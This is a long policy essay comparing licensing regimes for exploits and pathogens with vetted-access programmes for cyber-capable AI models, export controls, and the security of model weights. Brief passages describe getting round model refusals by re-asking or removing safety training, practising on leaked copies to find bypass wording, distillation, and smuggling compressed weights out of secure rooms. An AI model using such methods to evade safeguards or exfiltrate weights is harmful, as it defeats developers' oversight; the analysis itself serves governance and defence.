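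Security researchers objected that defenders share the same knowledge. To show a foreign software company that its product has a serious flaw, a researcher may have to explain how to exploit it. Under a broad reading of the rules, the researcher would need a licence first, and an international team responding to an attack might need several while the attackers were still inside the network. The Department of Commerce proposed its version of the rules in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, nearly all critical. Later that year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of legal uncertainty about moving exploits across borders.

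The United States dropped its proposal and went back to negotiate. In December 2017 Wassenaar's members exempted exchanging technical knowledge for vulnerability disclosure and for responding to cyber incidents. The disclosure exemption covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, and analysing it with them. A report to linux-distros fits that description well, sending an exploit to a friend who is just curious fits it less well, and selling one to a broker does not fit it at all.

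This distinction is sensible because it depends on what the recipient will do with the information. But it took four years to agree on, and the American rules did not take effect until March 2022. The arrangement also isn't directly binding, since each country writes and enforces its own rules. Russia, where Williams found his buyer, is a member, but China is not.

The drawbacks of licensing are easier to measure for microbes. Dias and colleagues (2010) compared scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the new American laws. They found that more scientists entered the field after 2002 and that collaboration between institutions generally grew, but that each paper required roughly two to five times as much government funding. The laws probably do not explain the whole increase, because funding rose steeply after the anthrax letters and some of it would have gone to new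 laboratories and projects that took years to produce papers.

Keeping a licence up to date also takes work. In 2024 the programme's officials approved 960 amendments to registrations, about four for every institution, and more than half changed the description of a research project. New applicants can wait years. One laboratory approved in 2024 had applied in 2019, and a second application from 2019 ended in withdrawal. The applicants may have caused some of the delay, since a new high-security laboratory takes years to build. Still, an outbreak would be over before such an applicant could help. The rules allow temporary exemptions in an emergency, but only for 30 days with one extension.

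The prospect of punishment may discourage honest reports as well as leaks. In January 2003 the plague researcher Thomas Butler of Texas Tech University reported that 30 vials were missing. The Scientist's *Of Cuffs and Custodians* reports that a grand jury later indicted him on 15 counts, including smuggling and lying to federal agents, but none for infecting anyone or breaking the new rules on select agents. A jury acquitted him of lying about the vials but convicted him on other charges, most of them financial, and he went to prison for two years. A scientist who heard about the case might hesitate to report an unexplained gap in an inventory. Openwall avoids this problem by setting no fixed penalty for a leak, but this also weakens the deterrent against deliberate leaks.

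### Who controls the licensing authority

The programme gives rejected applicants more protection than most trust networks do. It must explain which published criterion they failed, and they can appeal. However, the health secretary, whose department made the decision, also decides the appeal, and the government can legally rely on evidence it withholds from the applicant if disclosure could harm national security. All four people who appealed against a failed FBI check in 2024 lost. The original checks may have been accurate, or the appeal may offer little protection. Applicants who lose an appeal can still ask a court to review the result, unlike users whom GISAID has suspended.

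Regulated laboratories also have unusual ties to their regulators. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly manage the select agent programme and own laboratories that work with the agents. People at federal institutions hold 30% of all access approvals. The GAO concluded in 2017 that the programme was not structurally separate from all the laboratories it oversees. It helps that each agency can inspect the other's laboratories, but each still has an interest in not embarrassing its partner. There were no suspensions or revocations in 2024, which could reflect good compliance or lenient regulation, and the published figures cannot distinguish between them.

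Some scientists had expected another kind of capture, in which the cost of compliance would concentrate research in a few institutions that would then control who could work with these microbes. Dias and colleagues found no such concentration in joint papers.

A state can also use licences for its own purposes. The exports to Iraq suited American foreign policy at the time. In 2015 Italy gave Hacking Team, an Italian maker of spying software, a general licence to sell to dozens of countries, then withdrew it in 2016 after leaked files revealed some of the company's customers. Governments have a particular conflict of interest with exploits, because they regulate the trade and are also among its main buyers. Trenchant existed to supply exploits to governments. A licensing authority for exploits could work as the law intended and still leave flaws unrepaired because its own government wanted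 to use them.

### Why raw leak counts mislead

UK Biobank's 80 legal notices came to about 0.09% per researcher per year, and the select agent programme's nine losses in 2024 came to 0.10% per approved person, but the two rates measure different things. The notices concerned data that people had put on the public internet, while most of the losses were apparently inventory errors. Dividing the programme's 273 releases by its 8,902 approved people would also be misleading, because most of the releases came from laboratories whose staff are not among those people. The resulting rate would be about 30 times the rate for losses.

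Even a year with no reported thefts is only weak evidence that theft is rare. If each approved person stole material at a rate of *h* a year and laboratories noticed every theft, the chance of a year with no reports would be exp(−8,902*h*). That chance is 5% when *h* is about 337 in a million, so one year without reports cannot rule out a rate above 245 in a million, the highest that Grimes derived from exposed conspiracies. At 337 in a million, a group of 60 people would have almost a 10% chance of a theft over five years. Ten years without reports would lower the upper limit on the rate to about 34 in a million, but only if laboratories noticed every theft.

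Differences in detection rates can make the leakier of two systems look safer. Suppose that a licensed system and a trust network each have 1,000 members. In the licensed system, 1% of members leak each year and inspectors discover 90% of the leaks, so the public hears of nine. In the network, 5% leak each year and other members discover 10% of the leaks, so the public hears of five. The network appears safer even though it had five times as many leaks.

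Most trust networks do not publish enough to calculate a rough leak rate. Microsoft has confirmed one leak by a MAPP member but has not said how many people saw each notice. Nobody knows how many secrets passed through vendor-sec. Openwall's log of 139 reports is a rare exception, and outsiders can examine each case in it, which they cannot do for the American select-agent programme. US law bars the agencies from disclosing individual notices of theft, loss or release under freedom-of-information rules, although they may publish totals. Outsiders can therefore calculate a rate for select agents but cannot check whether a particular loss was really a clerical error.

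Prosecutions also make formal systems look worse. The Trenchant theft is public because the government prosecuted Williams and announced the result, whereas a network can expel a member quietly and leave no record. The best comparison would follow the same material before and after licensing. Microbes in the United States came under licensing starting in 1997, but there is no earlier count to compare with because laboratories had not been required to report transfers.

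## Vetted access to restricted AI models

The developer of a dangerous AI model can let vetted people use it through hosted access. Users send requests over the internet to computers the developer controls, which run the model and return its answers. The model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stay on those computers. The developer can log each request, block some with screening programs called classifiers, loosen the screening for customers it trusts, and close accounts.

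Closing an account achieves more than expulsion does in most trust networks, because a banned user has no copy of the model and can no longer run it. But the developer cannot take back the answers the model has already given. In *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, Shao (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model the company trained for security work, to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. By comparison, the linux-distros list received 17 reports about the kernel in ten months. An approved customer with such a model could collect many exploits before anyone noticed a problem, and anyone could copy them like any other file.

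### From invitations to applications

Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. Companies including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft received access on 7 April (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). The scheme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let the makers of critical software fix flaws before criminals had a similar model. Anthropic gave access to about 40 to 50 organisations at first. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, it had no formal application programme for Mythos, and organisations lobbied privately for access for two months. By early June more than 200 companies and governments had access.

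OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme opened in February with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Within two months of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI was offering vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-5.5 and Mythos attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten runs and Mythos in three, too small a difference to show that either was better. Glasswing's members therefore had a head start of weeks before a comparable model reached a wider group.

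In August Anthropic began offering more defenders the benefits of Claude Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. Anthropic put Mythos 5 into a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and began working with security companies to build the model into their own tools. A customer of such a tool might receive a patch but could not ask for an exploit. This keeps the number of direct users small while many more people benefit. However, a list of unpatched flaws is itself sensitive, so the product must restrict customers to scanning code they own.

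On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access with a public application form. Until then, Anthropic had run two separate programmes, Glasswing for Mythos and an older verification programme that loosened the safeguards on its less powerful models. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), notes that only certain vetted American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 before the change. Google now runs a similar scheme, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on cyber work.

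### Who gets in and what they may do

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and the overview of Daybreak, OpenAI's current name for its programme, describe the following tiers.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
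| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations, with a few individual exceptions | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |

A member's tier matters more than admission to the programme, because Blue members gained almost nothing by passing the checks when they made the kind of security requests OpenAI tested. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives the August results for how often OpenAI's models complied with these requests. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of the requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only to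 Red users, complied with 95%.

Neither company's published criteria require anyone to vouch for an applicant. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access by showing that it belongs to a recognised association of security teams, holds a testing accreditation, or has recently been publicly credited with finding a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a client reference or redacted document from the past year. These criteria rely on records that a stranger can check, as does Openwall's test of how quickly a distribution has fixed flaws. They also favour people already established in the industry. An independent researcher who writes exploits can normally apply only for the lower tier at either company.

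Both companies check identity more strictly than GISAID does. An individual applying to Anthropic must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, verify their identity and use a physical security key to sign in. Because a password alone is not enough to sign in, the key makes it harder to borrow a colleague's login, as hospitals said people had done in the UK Biobank cases.

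Software enforces some of the rules. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users on Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose special access until it removes the extra users. Other rules rely on customers to report truthfully. Organisations applying for Red Team Access must attest that they run background checks and use devices they control, but a company with poor security could make these claims falsely.

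The companies' rules on serving outside customers differ somewhat. OpenAI forbids members from using Daybreak in services for customers and directs companies that want to do so to a separate partner programme. Anthropic approves some external services case by case, provided that customers receive only finished work or limited results and never the model's raw output. Both companies require permission from the owner of the system being tested. Anthropic also bans extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data in every tier.

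### Logs and refusals

Anthropic requires participants to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can avoid this for internal work. OpenAI does not give Daybreak members zero data retention by default, and its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* tells organisations to request it separately. Those using GPT-6 Cyber through the API without retention generally also need an arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

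Retention makes a misused account easier to trace, which raises *q* in the earlier condition for deterring leaks. However, defenders' requests can contain details of unpatched flaws, so an intruder who read the logs might learn about weaknesses at hundreds of organisations at once, a larger version of the risk with the vendor-sec server. Anthropic is preparing an option for eligible customers to keep the data in cloud storage they control. That would spread the risk across many stores, but a customer planning to misuse the model would then control the storage holding the evidence.

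Applicants have few remedies if a company turns them down. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days and recommends stronger evidence, but its rules describe no appeal to anyone else. The company can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI sometimes lets failed applicants repeat the verification, but according to its troubleshooting guide, support staff cannot override the result or explain the checks behind it. The American select agent programme, by contrast, names the criterion an applicant failed.

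Checks on users can go wrong. OpenAI says a technical problem in its verification process led it to remove some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. A mistake like this could leave a defender without a useful tool while investigating an attack, and the company that made the mistake would decide when to restore access.

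### A looser scheme for biology

Approval to use AI models for cyber work does not extend to dangerous biology. Anthropic keeps its biological safeguards in every cyber tier, and OpenAI has separate schemes for the two fields. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations its mainline models for legitimate work, after they provide details about themselves and their plans. GPT-Rosalind, a more specialised model, has its own application process.

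In May 2026 OpenAI started Rosalind Biodefense, which pays for selected developers to use the Rosalind model on defences such as early warning of outbreaks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, qualified applicants worldwide can apply, including universities, non-profits and companies whose projects have a clear public benefit. Some US and allied government bodies can also request access for approved health and biodefence work. Early participants include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which uses AI to help design and test possible medical countermeasures, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development.

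The announcement describes the kinds of project OpenAI wants, but it doesn't list the evidence applicants need, as the cyber tiers do, or give terms for data retention or appeals. Such flexible rules become harder to defend as a programme outgrows the size at which staff can study each project, because a rejected laboratory cannot tell whether OpenAI doubted its safety, disliked its project or preferred a better-known institution.

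A short head start also helps defenders less in biology. Glasswing's members could release a patch within weeks of finding a flaw. The vaccine coalition aims to have a vaccine ready 100 days after someone identifies a new threat, with manufacturing and distribution still to follow. Two months' notice could therefore help defenders protect a web browser but would do much less against a new virus.

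### What Glasswing achieved, and who else got in

Anthropic says Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 in its Firefox browser. But as with Copy Fail, a flaw remains dangerous until the people who run the software install a fix. Six months after the launch, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It announced free scans for open-source projects and help for operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

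*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that a small group of outsiders used Mythos through a contractor's environment in April. They reportedly had access from the day Anthropic announced the model, still had it about two weeks later, and had not used it for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, was unsurprised because he thought thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also thought that if a random online group could get in, China must have too, but he offered no evidence.

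Lindner's point about numbers fits the earlier leak formula, but hosted access changes what happens after a breach. If a programme has 5,000 users and each has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, there will be five breaches a year on average. If the users held copies of a secret file, outsiders would almost certainly have it within a year and would keep it. If the users held only accounts and the developer took two weeks to close each breach, outsiders would have access for about ten weeks of the year in total. Closing each breach within a day would cut that to five days.

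A developer can therefore admit more people than linux-distros could, if it notices intruders quickly. The April incident is a poor sign. Two weeks is long enough to produce many exploits, and Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that its own monitoring may not have detected the intrusion.

### The government becomes a second gatekeeper

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed agencies to create a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, and had the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also directed officials to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, a developer could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before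 giving it to other "trusted partners", and would work with the government to choose those partners. The public would get access after the partners, so it could wait longer than 30 days.

The order also states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing of new AI models. That wording does not limit other laws, and ten days later the Department of Commerce used one to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. Its letter, dated 12 June, required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Mythos or Fable models, even an Anthropic employee working in the United States. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos for the general public, with protections that diverted risky requests to a weaker model. A US company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could get round those protections. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short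 notice, and switched off both models worldwide.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the legal basis was new. Commerce relied partly on its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and partly on rules against helping foreign military intelligence. It had never treated access to an AI model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had published opinions that using software remotely, without receiving its code or the underlying technology, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which implies that it might not already have that authority. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

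Commerce sent a second letter on 26 June that exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It did not mention Fable 5. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, roughly 20 at first. OpenAI did so at the government's request, and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July the government cleared a wider release. By October a later version of Fable was also generally available.

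The arrangement became more permanent. In mid-July Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. On 4 August officials presented the finished framework to leading AI companies at the White House, but the White House declined to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said it doesn't clearly define either condition. Models under review must stay in high-security environments, with limits on access even for the developer's own staff. The framework appears to exclude models whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese models that worry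 Washington most.

### Are the companies kingmakers?

Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they now help decide which security companies can use the best tools. A company with early access could build products that its excluded rivals cannot match. The developers also profit, since they can sell a dangerous capability while presenting themselves as careful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", though OpenAI was also selling restricted access. Kantrowitz's old argument about secrets applies here, because restricting a model to chosen companies gives it prestige.

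The first group also included businesses close to Anthropic. Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, received Mythos in April. That is a conflict of interest, but there was a good reason to include Amazon, since an enormous number of other organisations depend on its systems. The same goes for Apple and Microsoft. A gatekeeper with no products to sell would also have had good reason to choose these companies, so their inclusion is weak evidence of capture. Refusing a well-qualified competitor of Anthropic's partners would be stronger evidence, but neither company's programme pages report how many applicants it refuses or why.

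Anthropic's changes since August partly address the charge of favouritism. Security firms outside the first group can build products on Mythos, and applicants can see what evidence they need. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software, whose volunteers could seldom have lobbied for an invitation. OpenAI states that buying its services does not guarantee a place in Daybreak. These commitments make favouritism easier to spot, but the developers still write the criteria, apply them and hear any complaints, as GISAID does.

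An applicant rejected by one developer can apply to another, whereas a user suspended by GISAID has few alternatives. But having several developers also makes vetting less effective. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each assess applicants independently and wrongly approve 5% of malicious ones, a malicious applicant who applies to all three has about a 14% chance of being approved by at least one. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most lenient developer decides for everyone. The companies could share the names of people they have removed for misuse, as long as someone outside the companies could correct mistaken entries. Otherwise one company's error would shut a defender out of every programme.

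### A whitelist without published rules

People with differing politics have criticized the government's role. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bipartisan bill on AI oversight, said officials were choosing winners "company by company" without a law or process for doing so. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, and that the government had largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the rules. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models with a government seal of approval.

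The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the most detailed case against the system. It argues that the June letter to Anthropic turned every later request into a threat, so OpenAI had little choice when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6. It also notes that the Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic in court since February and that the administration has a record of punishing opponents. It warns that without published rules, a president could give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. That example is hypothetical, and the think tank concedes that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate.

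The government can make a reasonable case for having acted in June. Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos could help attackers, and Mayer Brown finds a factual basis in the public record for worrying about foreign military intelligence. A private company should not have the only say over a tool that could damage other people's infrastructure. OpenAI's customers waited less than two weeks for the wider release. The case for stopping Fable was weaker. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis. Mythos, the stronger model, came back first, but it was returning to named organisations, whereas anyone could have signed up for Fable.

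Secrecy is also justified for parts of the framework. Publishing the government's test questions could help people who want to build cyber weapons, and developers could train their models to do well on the tests. Neither risk arises from explaining who may become a trusted partner or how a rejected company can object. Publishing the full list of partners might show attackers which organisations to target for access, but an independent body could inspect the list in private. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes strong demand for places on the list while the rules for joining remained unexplained.

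The executive order gives no recourse to a company that officials leave off the trusted-partner list, because it expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government. Anthropic reviews applications for its top tier in collaboration with the US government, so a rejected applicant may not know which of the two objected. Applicants to the select agent programme, by contrast, have published criteria and can go to court. The trusted-partner list gives officials as much discretion as an informal trust network has, and they can back their decisions with export controls.

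Outsiders could not tell if officials had favoured anyone improperly, though none of this proves that they have. Favouritism in Glasswing would also have been invisible to them before October, but the developers have since published their criteria. The government had not published its criteria by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It still had not by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was asking which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

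The companies' own programmes kept growing in the autumn. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of Daybreak Red customers, who each needed separate approval for it, and planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks. OpenAI also limits the looser safeguards on its newer general-purpose models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, to Red members. By early December Anthropic's programme covered Mythos 5.2. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, but Red Team decisions were taking longer because of high demand. From 15 December even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant sign-in, and Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived access keys, which an outsider could copy and use.

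## Could a trust network hold AI model weights?

Vetted users of Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber never receive the models' weights. Giving them copies would remove most of the developers' control. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) explains that a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of the calculations that use the weights. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words of text, and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Building an equivalent model from scratch is much harder. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million.

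Someone who runs a private copy of a model can send it any request, and nobody will log the request, block it or close the account. Training a model to refuse harmful requests adds little protection, because people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got round this by asking a few more times.

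Patching a flaw disables an exploit that depends on it, but no patch can disable a leaked model, because its holder can use it to look for other flaws. The developer can update the version it hosts but not the leaked copies, some of which may be on machines with no internet connection. A holder can also duplicate the files in hours, whereas someone with a stolen vial of bacteria needs a laboratory to grow more.

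### Three early trials

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of its four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce misleading text. It released two more in May and August and the largest in November. Two Brown University students had already published a replica of the largest version in August, so OpenAI kept that version private for nine months, but others could get a similar model after six. OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 only through its own interfaces, which let it filter violent and sexual content, as The Decoder notes.

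Meta's release of LLaMA was closer to a trust network. On 24 February 2023 the company announced the four language models and invited researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry to apply for them. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said it would decide on applications case by case and license the models only for non-commercial research. Approved applicants received the weights themselves.

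A week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, the link spread quickly, and someone proposed adding it to Meta's page for the model's code. *Runaway LLaMA* describes how Meta sent takedown requests while other people put up new copies. The weights had stayed restricted for about as long as a typical embargo on linux-distros, but Meta had set no date for the restriction to end.

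Two US senators blamed the admissions process. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Hawley's office, describes Meta's vetting as apparently minimal and quotes the senators' complaint that anyone could now use the model "without monitoring or oversight". Stricter vetting might have delayed the leak, but one recipient was enough to end the arrangement for everybody, and Meta had no way to limit the damage afterwards. The company told Fortune (2023) and other outlets that it would continue its open research, and it later let the public download Llama models directly.

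The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. According to The Decoder, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and an anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day. In early tests, the model mostly matched or beat Mistral's best public model. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral may never have checked the employee, even though it had chosen the customer. UK Biobank had the same problem with people who used a vetted colleague's login.

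No theft or leak of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026 has become public. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had left documents about an unreleased model in an unsecured data store, but the documents did not include the weights. The lack of known thefts is weak evidence of safety. National-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks that they knew of had never become public. A government that stole a model's weights would probably use them quietly, unlike LLaMA's leaker, who wanted people to have the model.

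### How long the secret has to last

Weights need to stay secret only until an equally capable open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, is available. After that, a leak gives attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore a rough measure of how long weights need to stay secret.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag closed ones by finding the first day that a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as a given open-weight model on an index of general ability. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

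The lag in cybersecurity appears to be longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, bases the 6-7 month estimate on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160 on a cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

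Other groups have made comparisons this year. The research group Epoch AI, which published Barry's analysis, has also estimated the average overall lag since January. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, matched an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, with closed models released before it. AISI tested GLM-5.2 in July and has since published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares those two models on simulated networks.

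| Source | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Overall | Leading models since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | Overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
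| AISI, December | Cybersecurity | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 months |

These estimates are much shorter than the five years assumed earlier for model weights, and they make a trust network look more practical. With the same illustrative network of 60 people, each with a 1% chance of leaking per year, the leak formula gives a 14% chance of exposure over three months and 30% over seven, compared with 95% over five years. If the network will accept only a 5% risk, it can share the weights with 20 people for three months or eight people for seven. Those limits have to include system administrators and anyone else who could copy the files, so a single research group might reach them.

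The useful life may also be longer than the published lags suggest. Raschka points out that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a model existed for three months before its release, a three-month lag means six months of secrecy, and the risk for 60 people rises to 26%. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The longer figure may be closer to the truth, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Ten months would put the risk at 39%.

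A model can also be close to the frontier overall but far behind in the skill that makes a leak dangerous. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind the frontier when its weights were released, by Raschka's measure. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in a joint evaluation by the American and British institutes, Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choosing on a target in any of 41 exploitation tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded in 20 on average.

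A network also cannot count on the lag staying the same. It would lengthen if the Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, and shorten if the closed developers' methods leaked. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that know-how, unlike weights, is not stored in one file, and that someone can pass on part of it in a brief conversation. Even if a network protected the weights perfectly, its members' former colleagues could still help a rival catch up.

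Because new models keep arriving, a network that receives each one always has weights worth stealing. If its membership and habits stay the same, it still has a 95% chance of at least one leak over five years. The short useful life of each model's weights limits how far ahead a leak would put an attacker, but it doesn't make leaks less frequent.

### Why catching up does not undo a leak

The lag measures how much a leak adds to what attackers can already download, not how much harm they can do. Defenders are no safer when an open-weight model catches up with a leaked one, because attackers then have two dangerous models instead of one.

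GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity, but it could still attack a browser used by millions of people. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the model studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. As with Dirty Frag, the public fixes revealed the flaws, and the model wrote working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The attack required only one click from the victim.

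Better defence ends the danger from a leaked model. If everyone had repaired the flaws the model could find, the copy would be nearly useless for hacking, whatever newer models could do. A leak in the first month therefore does more harm than one in the sixth, because defenders with access to the closed model have had less time to use it. In software, defenders can use a few months' head start to repair flaws, but the same head start helps much less in biology.

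A leaked copy can also endanger the hosted version of the same model. An attacker can practise on the copy unmonitored until they find wording that gets past the model's refusals, then try it on the developer's service. An unrelated open-weight model with the same test scores would be less useful for this.

### Use without possession

AI governance researchers use the term structured access for letting people use a model without giving them the weights, as the hosted programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI do. RAND recommends similar limits for a developer's own employees. Few of them need to read the full weights, so the developer can give the others an interface that lets them run the model but is designed to stop them copying the weights.

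Structured access still requires trust in the employees who maintain the system, and sometimes in many others. A speaker in *Security*, a presentation published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that staff at some developers still kept weights on laptops. Users also have to trust the developer not to misuse what it learns from their requests, and not to alter or withdraw the model in the middle of their work.

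Customers can also copy some of a model's ability through distillation, which means collecting many of its answers and training another model to imitate them. This works better with the model's step-by-step reasoning, which developers often hide. In October 2026 Xint, the company that found Copy Fail, reported a flaw in an OpenAI feature that let researchers move this reasoning between models. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, explains that the flaw could have made distillation cheaper. A developer can look for accounts that collect answers in bulk, but a customer who collects them slowly through several accounts may look like several ordinary customers.

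### Secure rooms and hardware

Some research requires examining or changing the weights directly. The developer could let approved scientists do this in a room it controls, on machines without an outside connection, and check whatever they take away. The proposed scheme for pathogen data and UK Biobank's platform work similarly.

RAND notes that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice. Their size also slows theft. If a model fills two terabytes and the room lets out at most one gigabyte of results a day, smuggling out the whole model in those results would take 2,000 days, much longer than the secret's useful life. However, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that compressing the files makes theft over a network considerably easier. If a thief could shrink this model to a twentieth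 of its size without ruining it, the theft would take 100 days. The daily limit would then have to be much lower, or someone would have to inspect the results more carefully.

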